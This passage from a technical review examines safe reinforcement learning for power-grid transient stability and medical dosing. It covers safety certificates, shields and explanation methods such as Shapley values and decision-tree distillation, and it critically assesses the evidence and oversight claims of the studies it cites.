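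Policies that start from random actions hardly ever keep the generators in step, so nearly every training run would end in the same penalty and the policies would learn nothing from it. The researchers therefore first train each policy to copy a conventional controller. Copying alone was not enough in their earlier work, where networks that reproduced a central controller's actions with small errors could not stabilise the grid when every generator had its own network. Small errors can add up because each action changes what the controllers observe next.

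The study tested eight faults, three of them absent from training, with each fault cleared after 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 seconds in separate trials. All 24 trials ended with the generators in step. The study reports a 72.4% cut in average settling time, and battery power between a fourteenth and a seventh of what a conventional central controller used.

These results are good, but 24 successes are weaker evidence than they appear. Even if all 24 tests were independent, the results would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 12%. If the result at a given location hardly depends on the clearing time, there are effectively eight tests and the bound is 31%. For new faults there are only three tests, and the bound is 63%. The simulation also represents each generator by the swing equation alone. And the method uses the network that remains after the fault to recalculate which neighbours' data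 each policy uses, so a real grid would need a way to identify the lost line and update those links within a fraction of a second.

Gao, Xu and colleagues, from China Southern Power Grid and the equipment maker NR Electric, want to use RL to plan the disconnection of generators, a cruder way to keep the remaining ones synchronized. The companies' involvement suggests that operators take the problem seriously, but it is not evidence that a learned controller has disconnected a real generator.

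### Certificates for faults

A certificate is a mathematical condition from which a designer can prove that a controller is safe. The equal-area criterion already supplies one for a single machine, because it amounts to a limit on a Lyapunov function, the kind of energy measure described earlier:

V = (H / ω_s)(dδ/dt)² + P_max (cos δ₀ − cos δ) − P_m (δ − δ₀)

The first term is the energy of the rotor's extra speed, and the other two measure how far its angle has moved. In the example, V equals 1.81 when the rotor is at rest at the point of no return. The machine stays in synchronism if the breakers clear the fault after 0.25 seconds, when V is 1.40, but loses it if they take 0.30 seconds, when V is 2.23.

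If a battery then injects power u, V changes at a rate of u × dδ/dt. A policy that absorbs power whenever the rotor is fast and injects it whenever the rotor is slow can therefore only lower V. A designer can build that rule into the structure of a neural network, so that it holds however badly the network is trained. The proof requires V to start below 1.81, so it does not cover a machine that has already gained too much speed. The proof also requires an up-to-date speed measurement. If the measurement is delayed, the battery may inject power when it should absorb it, which adds energy to the swing. For a grid with many generators and lossy lines, engineers generally have no exact function of this kind and use approximations.

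Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning in Power Systems*, use a model of one machine to calculate a set of angles and speeds from which some action can always keep the machine within its limits, however demand varies within a stated range. The last layer of the policy's network can output only actions that keep the machine inside that set. In simulation, this policy kept the machine within its limits throughout training, while a policy that was only penalized for violations continued to violate them in both training and testing.

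The guarantee holds only for disturbances within the stated range, which for Tabas and Zhang means fluctuations in demand and renewable generation. In the earlier example, a short circuit instantly removes exports equal to 80% of the machine's rating, and the battery would have to absorb all of that power to keep the rotor from accelerating during the fault. A certificate for faults must either allow for this or start when the breakers open. If it starts then, it can't ensure that the machine is still inside the safe set.

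*A Barrier-Certificated Reinforcement Learning Approach for Enhancing Power System Transient Stability* (2023) applies barrier certificates to RL for responding to faults. Kushwaha and Biron list as unsolved for Lyapunov methods whether a certificate approximated by a neural network stays valid when conditions differ from those in training. This is a central difficulty for learned certificates in general. Such differences are normal in emergency control, because every fault that takes out a line changes the grid.

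### Is the "real microgrid" real?

A microgrid is a small network that can run disconnected from the main grid, or "islanded". An islanded microgrid is a demanding test of emergency control because it has little inertia and must hold its frequency steady without the main grid. It is also small enough that a trial on real equipment is conceivable.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Transient Stability Control for Islanded Microgrids With Topology Reconfiguration* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), written with researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, addresses a microgrid whose layout changes as operators open and close switches. Simulating every fault in detail would make training slow, so the team trains the RL controller on a statistical model that predicts how stable the microgrid will be after an action and how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm adjusts the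 penalty for instability as it learns.

In the reported case studies on "a real islanded microgrid", the controller met all hard constraints. The phrase most likely means a model of an existing microgrid, because the policy learned from a statistical surrogate and the published summary mentions no hardware and no faults on live equipment. According to the wider 2024 review by Su and colleagues, which has the same lead author, real-world RL environments are relatively rare and occur mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management, while grid applications mostly use simulation. Without a description of a physical test, the study should count as simulation.

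The claim about hard constraints also needs care because the stability requirement is probabilistic. Suppose the statistical model predicts a stability margin of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, where a negative margin means collapse. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the predicted chance of collapse is 0.6%, which meets a requirement of 99% probability of stability. If the true standard deviation is 0.03, the chance is 4.8%, and the same action fails the requirement. The constraint holds on the real microgrid only if the model estimates the size of its errors accurately, including for layouts that were rare in its training data.

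*Hierarchical Time-Series Assessment and Control for Transient Stability Enhancement in Islanded Microgrids* reports both simulated and experimental results for an islanded microgrid in south China. Its controller uses neural networks but not RL, so the results show that physical experiments are possible, but not how a learned RL policy would perform in one.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Frequency and Voltage-Constrained Networked Microgrid Restoration* (Selim, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulates restarting a microgrid after a blackout on the IEEE 123-bus network, another standard test case. The controller stays within a 5% allowance for violations of the limit on how unevenly the power sources share the load. This result concerns bringing voltages up in an orderly way. It differs from work on faults, with which it is easily confused, because the grid does not have to survive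 a short circuit.

Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, use imitation learning instead of RL, partly because RL needs so many training samples. They calculate the best response to each of many disturbances in advance, then train a neural network to imitate those responses under a Lyapunov condition. The network controls when wind turbines release some of the energy in their rotors to support the frequency.

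One of their early tests shows why the stability condition is needed. Without it, a simple linear controller that imitated the calculated response kept the first dip in frequency within its limit, but the frequency then swung more and more widely. The controller would have passed a test that recorded only the nadir. With a stability condition, the frequency settled.

The main test is a simulation of a microgrid with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines, based on a standard 33-node network. When demand exceeds supply by 0.75 MW, the frequency initially falls at about 5.6 Hz per second, by the formula above. It drops to about 59.35 Hz without the learned controller, below the limit of 59.5 Hz, and to about 59.5 Hz with it. The turbines are simulated, although the paper's abstract describes the controllers as "deployed" in wind turbines.

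The method proves less than the guaranteed performance in the paper's title. The Lyapunov condition guarantees that a simplified linear model returns to its normal state, but not that the frequency stays above 59.5 Hz on the way. In tests on the simplified model, some runs fell slightly below this limit because the network imitated the calculated response imperfectly. Kamal and colleagues suggest setting a stricter limit in training to leave room for such errors, and point out that relays would usually not respond to such a brief dip. The proof doesn't extend to the full nonlinear simulation. All the disturbances were power imbalances, so the study covers frequency stability but not whether generators stay in step after a fault.

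### Whether to use reinforcement learning here at all

Operators already have relays and special protection schemes, which are preset actions for particular faults. An engineer can read a relay's threshold and timer and test it against every combination that matters. A relay also needs no communication link, which saves milliseconds that matter on a grid where the critical clearing time is 0.28 seconds. RL is weakest in these respects because its training can't cover every fault and measurements from several substations take time to arrive. Nobody can question its action before it happens, so an explanation can only help in a later review.

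RL is proposed for emergency control because fixed rules are getting harder to write. Preset tables work when a few typical conditions describe the grid. But a table covering 50 fault locations, three clearing times, ten levels of demand, ten levels of wind and solar output and 100 lines that might already be out of service would need 1.5 million entries. A learned policy can respond to the conditions it measures without an entry for each one. Vu and colleagues also point out that the relays it would replace sometimes disconnect customers needlessly.

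Computing power doesn't decide between simulating every case and using RL. At ten seconds per simulation, a thousand processors could run all 1.5 million cases in just over four hours, and RL needs many simulations too. The advantage of RL is that it can interpolate between the cases it has seen. This is reasonable where results change smoothly, but they change abruptly at the edge of transient stability. A policy trained on safe outcomes at 600 and 665 MW would probably treat 670 MW the same way, even if 670 MW is unstable.

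Rotor-angle emergencies are therefore a poor first use for RL. The published tests are too few and too simplified to change that, and none of the field reports from power systems includes a transient-stability test. Load shedding for slow voltage recovery is more plausible, because a controller has a second or more to act and conventional relays can still operate if it does nothing. A more cautious design would use RL before the fault. Every few minutes, a policy could recommend which preset actions the protection scheme should have ready for the present conditions. Engineers could simulate the recommended actions against the most dangerous faults before accepting them, and the relays would still do the switching when a fault occurred.

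## What it means to explain a learned controller

Engineers who review a policy's recommendation will want to know why the policy made it. An explanation is an account of why a policy chose an action, or of how it behaves in general, in terms that a responsible person can check. Researchers use "explanation" for answers to four different questions. In the table's examples, a controller switches on a capacitor, which raises nearby voltages, when bus 17 is at 0.93 per unit.

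| Question | Usual form of the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | A score for each input | The voltage at bus 17 contributed most to the choice |
| What would have changed it? | A small change that leads to a different action, called a counterfactual | At 0.96 per unit, the controller would have done nothing |
| How does the policy behave overall? | Rules, or a map of typical behaviour | It switches on the capacitor whenever bus 17 is below 0.95 |
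| Why did a safety mechanism intervene? | The limit and the predicted violation | The shield blocked the action because it predicted 1.06 at bus 12 |

If a shield or safety layer changes an action, an explanation of the policy's choice is about a command the equipment never received. Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, train a battery controller on records from a campus building in Germany. Their software leaves the battery idle whenever a command would overcharge or over-drain it. An explanation based only on what the battery did would wrongly attribute those idle periods to the policy.

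### Readable policies, added explanations and fidelity

Some policies, such as a short list of rules, can be read directly. L3S's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Greater Transparency* describes one that divides the possible observations into regions and has a separate explanation for each component. Most policies for grids and patients are neural networks, so researchers add an explanation after training. The voltage controller in *XRL-LLM* is a small network, with 37 inputs, two layers of 64 units and nine possible actions. It still has about 7,200 adjustable numbers, and reading them would not tell an operator why the controller switched on a capacitor.

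An explanation added to a policy can misdescribe it. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what the policy computes or does. A policy that people can read directly has perfect fidelity because it is its own explanation. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that explanations extracted from trained policies are often inconsistent with the policies' behavior.

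The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of states in which the explanation predicts the policy's action. Like a violation rate, it depends heavily on which states the researchers count. If an emergency controller disconnects customers in 1% of steps, the rule "never disconnect anyone" agrees with it in the other 99%. But the rule is useless as an explanation because it is wrong in every case an operator would ask about. Researchers should report agreement separately for emergencies.

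A rule can also predict a policy's actions without using the same inputs. Two neighbouring buses usually have similar voltages, so a rule based on one may predict a policy that responds to the other. The rule and the policy will differ noticeably only when the two voltage readings diverge, for instance because a sensor fails.

### Dividing the credit among inputs

Shapley values are a common way to answer "why this action?" They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the controller's inputs and the winnings are its output. For input i out of n, the credit is:

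φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the controller's output when it has only those inputs. The second bracket is the change in output from adding input i to S. The first bracket weights each change so that the sum equals the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

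Suppose a controller decides how much load to disconnect from two inputs:

| Inputs available | Load to disconnect |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 MW |
| Voltage only | 30 MW |
| Frequency only | 10 MW |
| Both | 60 MW |

If voltage comes first, it adds 30 MW and frequency then adds another 30. If frequency comes first, it adds 10 MW and voltage then adds 50. Voltage's credit is the average of 30 and 50, or 40 MW, and frequency's is the average of 30 and 10, or 20 MW.

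The credits always add up to the difference between the output with all inputs and the output with none, here 60 MW. This property ensures only that the total is right, although *XRL-LLM* presents it as ensuring a complete and faithful account of the decision. Credits of 59 and 1 MW would also add up to 60 MW but would misdescribe this controller.

Two inputs give only four combinations to calculate, but 37 give about 137 billion, so software estimates the credits from a sample. *XRL-LLM* uses a method called KernelSHAP with 80 samples per explanation, little more than two for each credit. Errors could easily change the order of inputs with similar credits, which matters because the framework passes on only the top three.

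A neural network can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from reference data. The credit each input gets depends on those values. Suppose a policy disconnects 10 MW for every 0.01 that the voltage is below 1.00, and the voltage is 0.94. Compared with a normal voltage of 1.00, the low voltage accounts for 60 MW. Compared with 0.95, a typical value from records of a strained grid, it accounts for only 10 MW. Filling gaps can also create impossible situations, such as a very low voltage at one bus and a normal voltage at the neighboring bus, and the average includes the policy's responses to them.

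Averaging credits over many decisions gives a ranking of inputs for the policy as a whole. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Data-driven active corrective control in power systems* for a policy that adjusts generators on a simulated 36-bus grid to relieve overloaded lines. They use Deep-SHAP, a faster method that works backwards through the neural network. Because most grid records are uneventful, they first discard some of the normal states at random. This is sensible for explaining how the policy handles faults, but the ranking may differ from one for an ordinary day.

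### What the credit does not show

An operator cannot use a Shapley credit to tell how much the controller's output would change if an input were removed. In the two-input example, frequency has a credit of 20 MW, but without the frequency reading the controller would disconnect 30 MW less, because its output would fall from 60 MW to 30 MW with voltage alone. The credit is smaller because 20 MW of the total appears only when both readings are present, and the Shapley formula splits that part equally between them.

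The credits also don't identify the cause of the problem on the grid. Voltage and frequency might both be low because a power station has tripped, but the credits describe only how the policy used those readings. A faulty voltmeter would receive the same credit as an accurate one that gave the same reading.

The calculation doesn't include the effect of the action on the grid. The credits would be 40 and 20 whether disconnecting 60 MW restored the voltage or overloaded another line, and even if the grid needed 160 MW disconnected to avoid collapse. Li and colleagues claim that their method makes the control model more reliable as well as more transparent. An explanation added after training doesn't change the model's actions, so it can improve reliability only if somebody uses it to find and correct a fault.

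Another method removes an input and measures how much the policy's performance changes. Butt and colleagues use this kind of test along with decision trees. Their records run from 24 June to 25 September 2024, so the year, which is one of the controller's inputs, never varies and cannot help explain differences between the recorded decisions. The policy might still respond when the year changed to 2025. The summer data also can't show which inputs would matter in winter.

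### Copying a neural network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of questions about the inputs that ends in an action. Extracting one from a neural policy, a process also called distillation, usually takes four steps:

1. Run the trained network in a simulator and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Find the question, such as "is bus 7 below 0.91?", that best separates states with different actions.
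3. Repeat on each side of the split until each group has mostly one action, or the tree reaches its maximum size.
4. Run the tree in place of the network, and compare both its actions and the condition of the grid.

The last step matters because a few wrong actions can take the tree into states that the network never reached, for which the tree has no training examples. Developers can reduce this problem by recording the actions the network would take in those states and refitting the tree.

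Ordinary decision trees test one input at a time. Suppose a learned controller disconnects load when two bus voltages add up to less than 1.86. An ordinary tree can only approximate that boundary with a staircase of many tests. An oblique tree can test a weighted sum of inputs, so it needs just one. The smaller tree isn't always easier to understand, since an operator may struggle to interpret a weighted sum of 40 voltages. *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (2020) uses oblique trees with few inputs per test to recognise secure operating conditions.

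In *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2022) extract an oblique decision tree from an emergency controller that disconnects load when voltage is low. According to the abstract, the tree performed better than the original network and two other types of tree, but the abstract later describes its performance as "comparable". It gives no figures for the tree's size, its agreement with the network or any loss of control performance, so readers cannot judge from the abstract whether the tree is readable or faithful.

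Dai and colleagues suggest that dispatchers could consult the tree as an explanation when making the final decision, or that the tree could replace the network on field devices with little computing power. A tree that replaces the network doesn't need to agree with it, but does need its own safety tests. If the tree is used as an explanation, outperforming the network is a reason for suspicion, because the tree must sometimes act differently from the network it is supposed to explain.

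*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* reports a similar result for a neural network policy that changes how lines connect on a simulated 14-bus grid. The researchers collected data mainly from heavily loaded states, then fitted a decision tree and a random forest, which combines many trees. Both earned more reward and kept the grid running longer than the neural network did. The decision tree often chose the same action as the network, and nearly always chose one of the network's highest-ranked actions. However, the network relied mainly on line loadings, and the researchers found that the trees weighted the inputs differently. An operator could therefore use the tree to predict most of the network's actions but still be wrong about why the network chose them.

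### Making a shield readable

A shield can be hard to read too, because it may be a table with thousands of entries. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn such a table into small decision trees. Their method starts from a model of the system with a finite number of states. For each state s and action a, it calculates the risk of a violation within h steps:

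risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The second term is the risk from there on if the controller always takes the safest available action. The designer sets a maximum acceptable risk, ε, which sorts the states into four groups:

- In a safe state, every action has a risk of at most ε.
- In a critical state, only some actions do.
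- In a dangerous state, no action does, although no violation has happened yet. The shield then allows only the action with the lowest risk.
- In an unsafe state, the system has already broken the limit.

The user then has three levels of explanation. In an example with a car four metres from an obstacle, the first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between three and ten metres. The second shows that braking is the only permitted action below five metres. The third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would be two metres away at the next step, too close for braking to prevent a collision.

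This third level can mislead users. In a test where an agent crosses slippery ice, the designer permits a 7.5% risk of falling into a hole. For one blocked move, the explanation shows paths to a hole with a total probability of 8%. The algorithm adds likely paths only until their total exceeds the limit, so 8% is the minimum risk. A user who took it for the whole risk might think a very dangerous move was only just over the limit.

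Rieder and colleagues tested the method in simulations of ice grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 squares, a highway, and an aircraft taxiing along a centreline. The table gives the results for the highway and the aircraft. A tree's size is its number of nodes, counting both questions and final answers.

| Test | Entries in the shield | One tree for everything | First-level tree | Average second-level tree |
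|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The paper emphasises that the trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. Most of that reduction comes from replacing the table with a single tree. In the largest case, a single tree reduces 232,216 entries to 555 nodes, and the two levels together have about 102. In three of the six cases, the first-level tree and an average second-level tree together have slightly more nodes than the single tree. Dividing the explanation into levels helps most when the shield is complicated, which is when users most need it.

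The trees reproduce the shield's classifications exactly, but the shield is only as accurate as the model behind it. If the model underestimates a car's braking distance, the trees will reproduce that error and give a wrong reason for allowing an action. They also don't explain why the policy chose one permitted action over another.

The readability of the trees is less certain, because Rieder and colleagues measure it by tree size and leave a user study to future work. The small trees also depend on quantities that the designer supplies, such as the distance to the nearest hole. Applying the method to a power grid would require a drastically simplified model. Even if a designer rounded each of 30 bus voltages to one of ten levels, there would be 10³⁰ combinations.

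### Single decisions and overall behaviour together

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) combine an explanation of single decisions with a map of the whole policy. After the policy is trained, they fit two more neural networks, one to estimate an action's future reward and the other to estimate its future safety violations. This works for any fixed policy, because fitting the two networks requires only a record of its behaviour.

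xSRL builds its map with an existing method called CAPS, which groups similar states into the nodes of a graph and draws arrows for the actions that lead from one group to another. xSRL then adds the average estimated reward and risk to each node. If a separate safety policy can take over from the main policy, each arrow also shows which of the two usually made the decision. The averages can hide a rare danger. If nine states in a group have a risk of 2% and the tenth has 92%, the node displays 11%.

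The researchers used two simulated navigation tasks in which an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They also attacked the agent by forcing it to take harmful actions in risky states, then protected it in three ways. The table gives fidelity results for the first task, from about 2,000 steps per agent.

| Agent | Actions that the graph predicted correctly | Error in estimated risk |
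|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 63.4% | 44.5% |
| Original policy under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% |
| With a safety policy trained against an adversary | 34.3% | 33.2% |
| With a safety policy trained from expert demonstrations | 31.7% | 48.4% |
| Trained for reward and safety together | 32.4% | 62.8% |

The paper's introduction describes the graphs as accurate, with less than 33.5% error in estimated risk even under attack. Only one of the five agents has an error that low. For the three protected agents, the graph predicted the wrong action about two-thirds of the time. Continuous movements are harder to predict than a choice between two switches, but an operator could not use a graph that is wrong this often to anticipate what a protected agent would do.

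The study also tested whether people understood the explanations. It recruited 270 students and online participants and assigned 30 to each combination of three explanation types and three protected agents. They watched videos of the agent and answered questions about what it would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
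|---|---|---|
| Single decisions only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph helped, but adding explanations of single decisions made no difference for the unprotected agents. The size of the gain for protected agents is unclear because the overall score for the graph alone is 73.7%, but the separate results for the three agents average 64.5%. The gain is 4 points using the first figure and 13 using the second. In one comparison where participants had to pick the safer of two agents, 21 of 30 chose correctly with the combined explanation, compared with 25 with the graph alone.

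In Shefin and colleagues' work, the protection came from a shield that uses a risk estimate to decide when a safer policy should take over. The shield would work equally well if nobody looked at the graph, although the researchers describe safety as a product of explainability. The risk estimates did help to find weak points. Forcing harmful actions at half of the targeted states cut the original agent's safety score by about 72%.

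### Explanations written by a language model

A list of Shapley credits is hard for most operators to use. *XRL-LLM* passes the three largest credits to a language model, along with the bus voltages, the chosen action and a description of the network and its equipment. The model writes a short account of the situation, the reason for the action, its expected effect and what to monitor.

Across 30 scenarios, these accounts scored 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.09 for sentences from a fixed template and 2.46 for the raw credits. According to the method section, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the accounts and scored them. No operators read them. A model may give higher scores to text in its own style, so the scores are weak evidence that the accounts would help in a control room.

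The researchers also tested whether the credits identified the inputs that drove each decision:

1. Take an input with a large credit, such as the voltage at one bus.
2. Change the demand at that bus in the simulator so that its voltage moves towards normal.
3. Recalculate the power flow, which gives a physically possible set of voltages for the whole network.
4. Give the new state to the policy, and count the credit as faithful if the action changes.

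The faithfulness score for the top three inputs was 0.66 overall, rising from 0.52 under light demand to 0.81 under critical demand. The paper describes this score both as an average over the three inputs and as the share of cases where any of them changes the action. It must be the average, because the share could not be lower than the score for the top input alone, which was 0.86 under critical demand. Correcting a supposedly important input therefore left the action unchanged in about a third of these checks.

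Recalculating the power flow avoids impossible states, but it makes the result harder to interpret. Changing demand at one bus alters voltages elsewhere, and any of those voltages might have changed the action. Repeating the test with randomly chosen buses would show how often the action changes anyway. The researchers did compare Shapley values, which scored 0.65, with two other ways of assigning credit, which scored 0.53 and 0.46. This suggests the Shapley credits contain real information about the policy. But in the same comparison, the Shapley score under critical demand was 0.74, lower than the 0.81 in the main result.

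The test also covers only the credits, and the language model can add mistakes when it turns them into sentences. One of the paper's examples of a good explanation attributes low voltage at bus 17 to heavy demand on a downstream branch and recommends switching on the capacitor at bus 24 for local support. In the standard layout of this 33-bus network, bus 17 is at the far end of the main line, with nothing downstream. Bus 24 is on a separate branch that leaves the main line near the substation, so its capacitor would give bus 17 little help. The voltage at bus 17 may well have driven the policy's decision, so the credit could be right even though the explanation based on it is wrong.

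This mistake probably began in the description of the network, because the paper itself places bus 24 downstream of bus 17. A scoring model given the same description would be unlikely to detect the error. A better test would check each physical claim in the simulator. To check a claim that a capacitor will raise the voltage at bus 17, for example, one can switch the capacitor on in the simulator and measure the change. Sampling the model's output with more randomness also made explanations of the same decision less consistent in quality.

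### Explaining a treatment policy

Clinical researchers often judge an explanation by whether it agrees with medical reasoning. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by Kim and colleagues that uses offline RL to manage drugs that can damage the kidneys of critically ill patients. The system models eight serious outcomes, including acute kidney injury and septic shock. The paper reports that the system's recommendations are interpretable and consistent with clinical reasoning, but it doesn't mention a test of whether the explanations match what the policy computes.

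A doctor's agreement with an explanation can't replace a test of what the policy responds to. Suppose a policy recommends stopping an antibiotic, and the explanation cites a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A doctor would probably accept that reason, even though the policy may be responding to how often staff ordered the creatinine test. In the training records, staff tested more often when they were already worried about a patient, so the policy could then fail in a hospital that tests every patient daily. To find out, researchers could change the creatinine value while holding the number of tests constant, then do the reverse, and see which change affects the recommendation.

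Approval from users has the same weakness. Songserm and colleagues' system proposes how to divide a regional health budget in Thailand. They report 91% acceptance among stakeholders and 89.3% agreement between its strategies for individual health areas and experts' rules of thumb. These figures suggest people found the proposals reasonable, but don't measure the fidelity of any explanation.

The safety rules in an insulin pump are much easier to explain than a learned policy. When the cap on active insulin reduces a dose, the pump can display the proposed dose, the cap and the amount of insulin still active. The patient can check the subtraction, and the explanation is exactly what the pump calculated. This explains why the pump reduced the dose, but not why the neural network proposed the original dose.

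## Why these settings are said to demand explanation

Many researchers treat explanation as a condition for using RL on grids and patients. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, call it a critical requirement for deployment, and *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* holds that human operators must be able to audit a controller's recommendations. Neither work tests the claim. The argument behind it usually has five steps:

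1. No test or certificate covers every situation that a controller will meet.
2. A responsible person must therefore be able to accept, refuse or override its actions.
3. That person needs reasons in order to do so well.
4. When something goes wrong, somebody has to find the cause and repair it.
5. The rules require explanation.

If the rules did require it, that would settle the matter for a developer even if the rest of the argument failed.

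### Relying on tests alone

Tests can't cover everything, and even a long clean record leaves room for a failure rate that matters. The same is true of drugs, and London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribe drugs nobody can fully explain. They gave aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they give lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works. They rely on evidence of what the drugs do. London argues that doctors should judge AI tools in the same way, by demonstrated accuracy, and should not prefer a less accurate tool because it is easier to explain. He also argues that because medicine's causal knowledge is often incomplete, requiring an explanation that fits it gives less protection than it seems to.

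I find no good answer to this for a diagnostic tool whose results doctors can check against confirmed diagnoses.

A controller is harder to judge this way. A dosing policy changes what happens to the patient, so researchers can't tell from old records how patients would have done on its doses. Nobody can stage hundreds of short circuits on a live grid. Retraining also changes a policy, whereas a drug stays the same from year to year. London's standard would therefore require a proper trial of an insulin controller, and an emergency grid controller may have no direct way to meet it. The lack of testing is a reason to distrust a controller, but an explanation would not replace a test.

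Explanations can still show engineers which situations to test, but the evidence of safety then comes from the tests.

### Who can refuse an action

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written at the French grid operator RTE, lists responsibility, accountability and explainability as essential to running a grid and says that only people can reasonably provide them today. It argues that software should recommend actions and leave the decision to the operator. An operator may have information that a policy lacks, such as that a repair crew is working beside a line.

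An operator can refuse an action, however, only if there is time to do so. Suppose a fault is about to pull a generator out of step, and the controller has to disconnect some generation within 200 milliseconds. An operator reading at an ordinary speed of four words a second could not finish the first word of an explanation in that time, so if approval were required, the action would always come too late. Engineers can still refuse in advance by deciding which generators the controller may disconnect and capping the total, and they can switch the controller off if they stop trusting it. They already make similar decisions for relays.

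Medical devices raise a different problem because they may act while the wearer is asleep and cannot read an explanation. A brain stimulator may adjust itself many times a minute, and a defibrillator has to act within seconds. An insulin pump that makes a decision every five minutes leaves enough time to read an explanation, but it makes 96 decisions during eight hours of sleep. Waking the wearer makes sense only when they can do something useful, such as eat sugar. If 1% of the pump's decisions set off an alarm, the wearer would wake about once a night, which many people would not tolerate for long.

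In both cases the responsible person approves a policy and its limits rather than each action. The demand for human control still applies in this weaker form, but it changes which explanations are useful.

| | At the moment of action | Before approval | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Operator, doctor or patient | Engineers, clinicians and regulators | Investigators, and anyone harmed |
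| What they want to know | Should this action go ahead? | Where might the policy fail? | Why did it do that, and could it happen again? |
| Grid action within 200 ms | No use | Useful | Useful |
| Implant in a sleeping wearer | Useful only with an alarm worth waking for | Useful | Useful |
| Dispatch advice every five minutes | Possibly useful | Useful | Useful |

There is also a middle course between approving every action and approving none. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe a competition in which RL agents ran a simulated grid and could warn an operator when they had little confidence in their own actions. To discourage constant warnings, the organisers gave the operator a limited budget of attention:

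budget(next) = budget(now) − 1 after an alarm, or budget(now) + 1.5/288 otherwise, up to a maximum of 3

A day has 288 five-minute steps, and an agent can raise about 1.5 alarms a day, so the operator has to look at roughly one step in 200. Each alarm identifies which of three regions the agent predicts will have trouble. The alarms counted for 30% of the score and the cost of running the grid for the other 70%.

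Marot and colleagues observe that transparency isn't always necessary for credibility, since people could trust a perfect agent without it. Real agents are not perfect, and the scheme depends on an agent detecting when it is about to fail, so a policy that is confidently wrong sends no alarm. The formula is also only a model of attention, so the competition can't show how well a real operator would take over after hours with nothing to do.

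### Whether explanations improve decisions

When a person does have time to decide, experiments can test whether an explanation helps. The main danger is automation bias. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a tendency to disregard contrary information, or not look for it, once an AI has offered a solution. An explanation might counter this bias by giving the person something to check, but it might also make bad advice more persuasive.

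Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) think the second risk is serious. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, they argue that current methods cannot reliably justify individual decisions. A heat map on a chest X-ray, for example, shows which region affected the model's answer but not what it was about that region. The doctor has to guess, and may assume the model used a medically sensible feature when it did not. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, though they accept that explanations can help developers examine a model's overall behaviour.

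*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment, which used a real RL system. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The RL system, AI Clinician, had learned from the records of 17,083 patients. It sorts a patient into one of 750 groups and suggests doses for that group.

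Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice. In some they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed for similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. The table shows how far their prescriptions moved, in either direction, from those of doctors who saw only the data for the same patients.

| Extra information | Change in fluid (mL per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | Time per case |
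|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83 s |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 s |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 | 79 s |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 s |

The AI's advice clearly influenced the doctors, but explaining it made no noticeable difference. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher were no more likely to follow the explained advice. This is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask users whether they liked an explanation.

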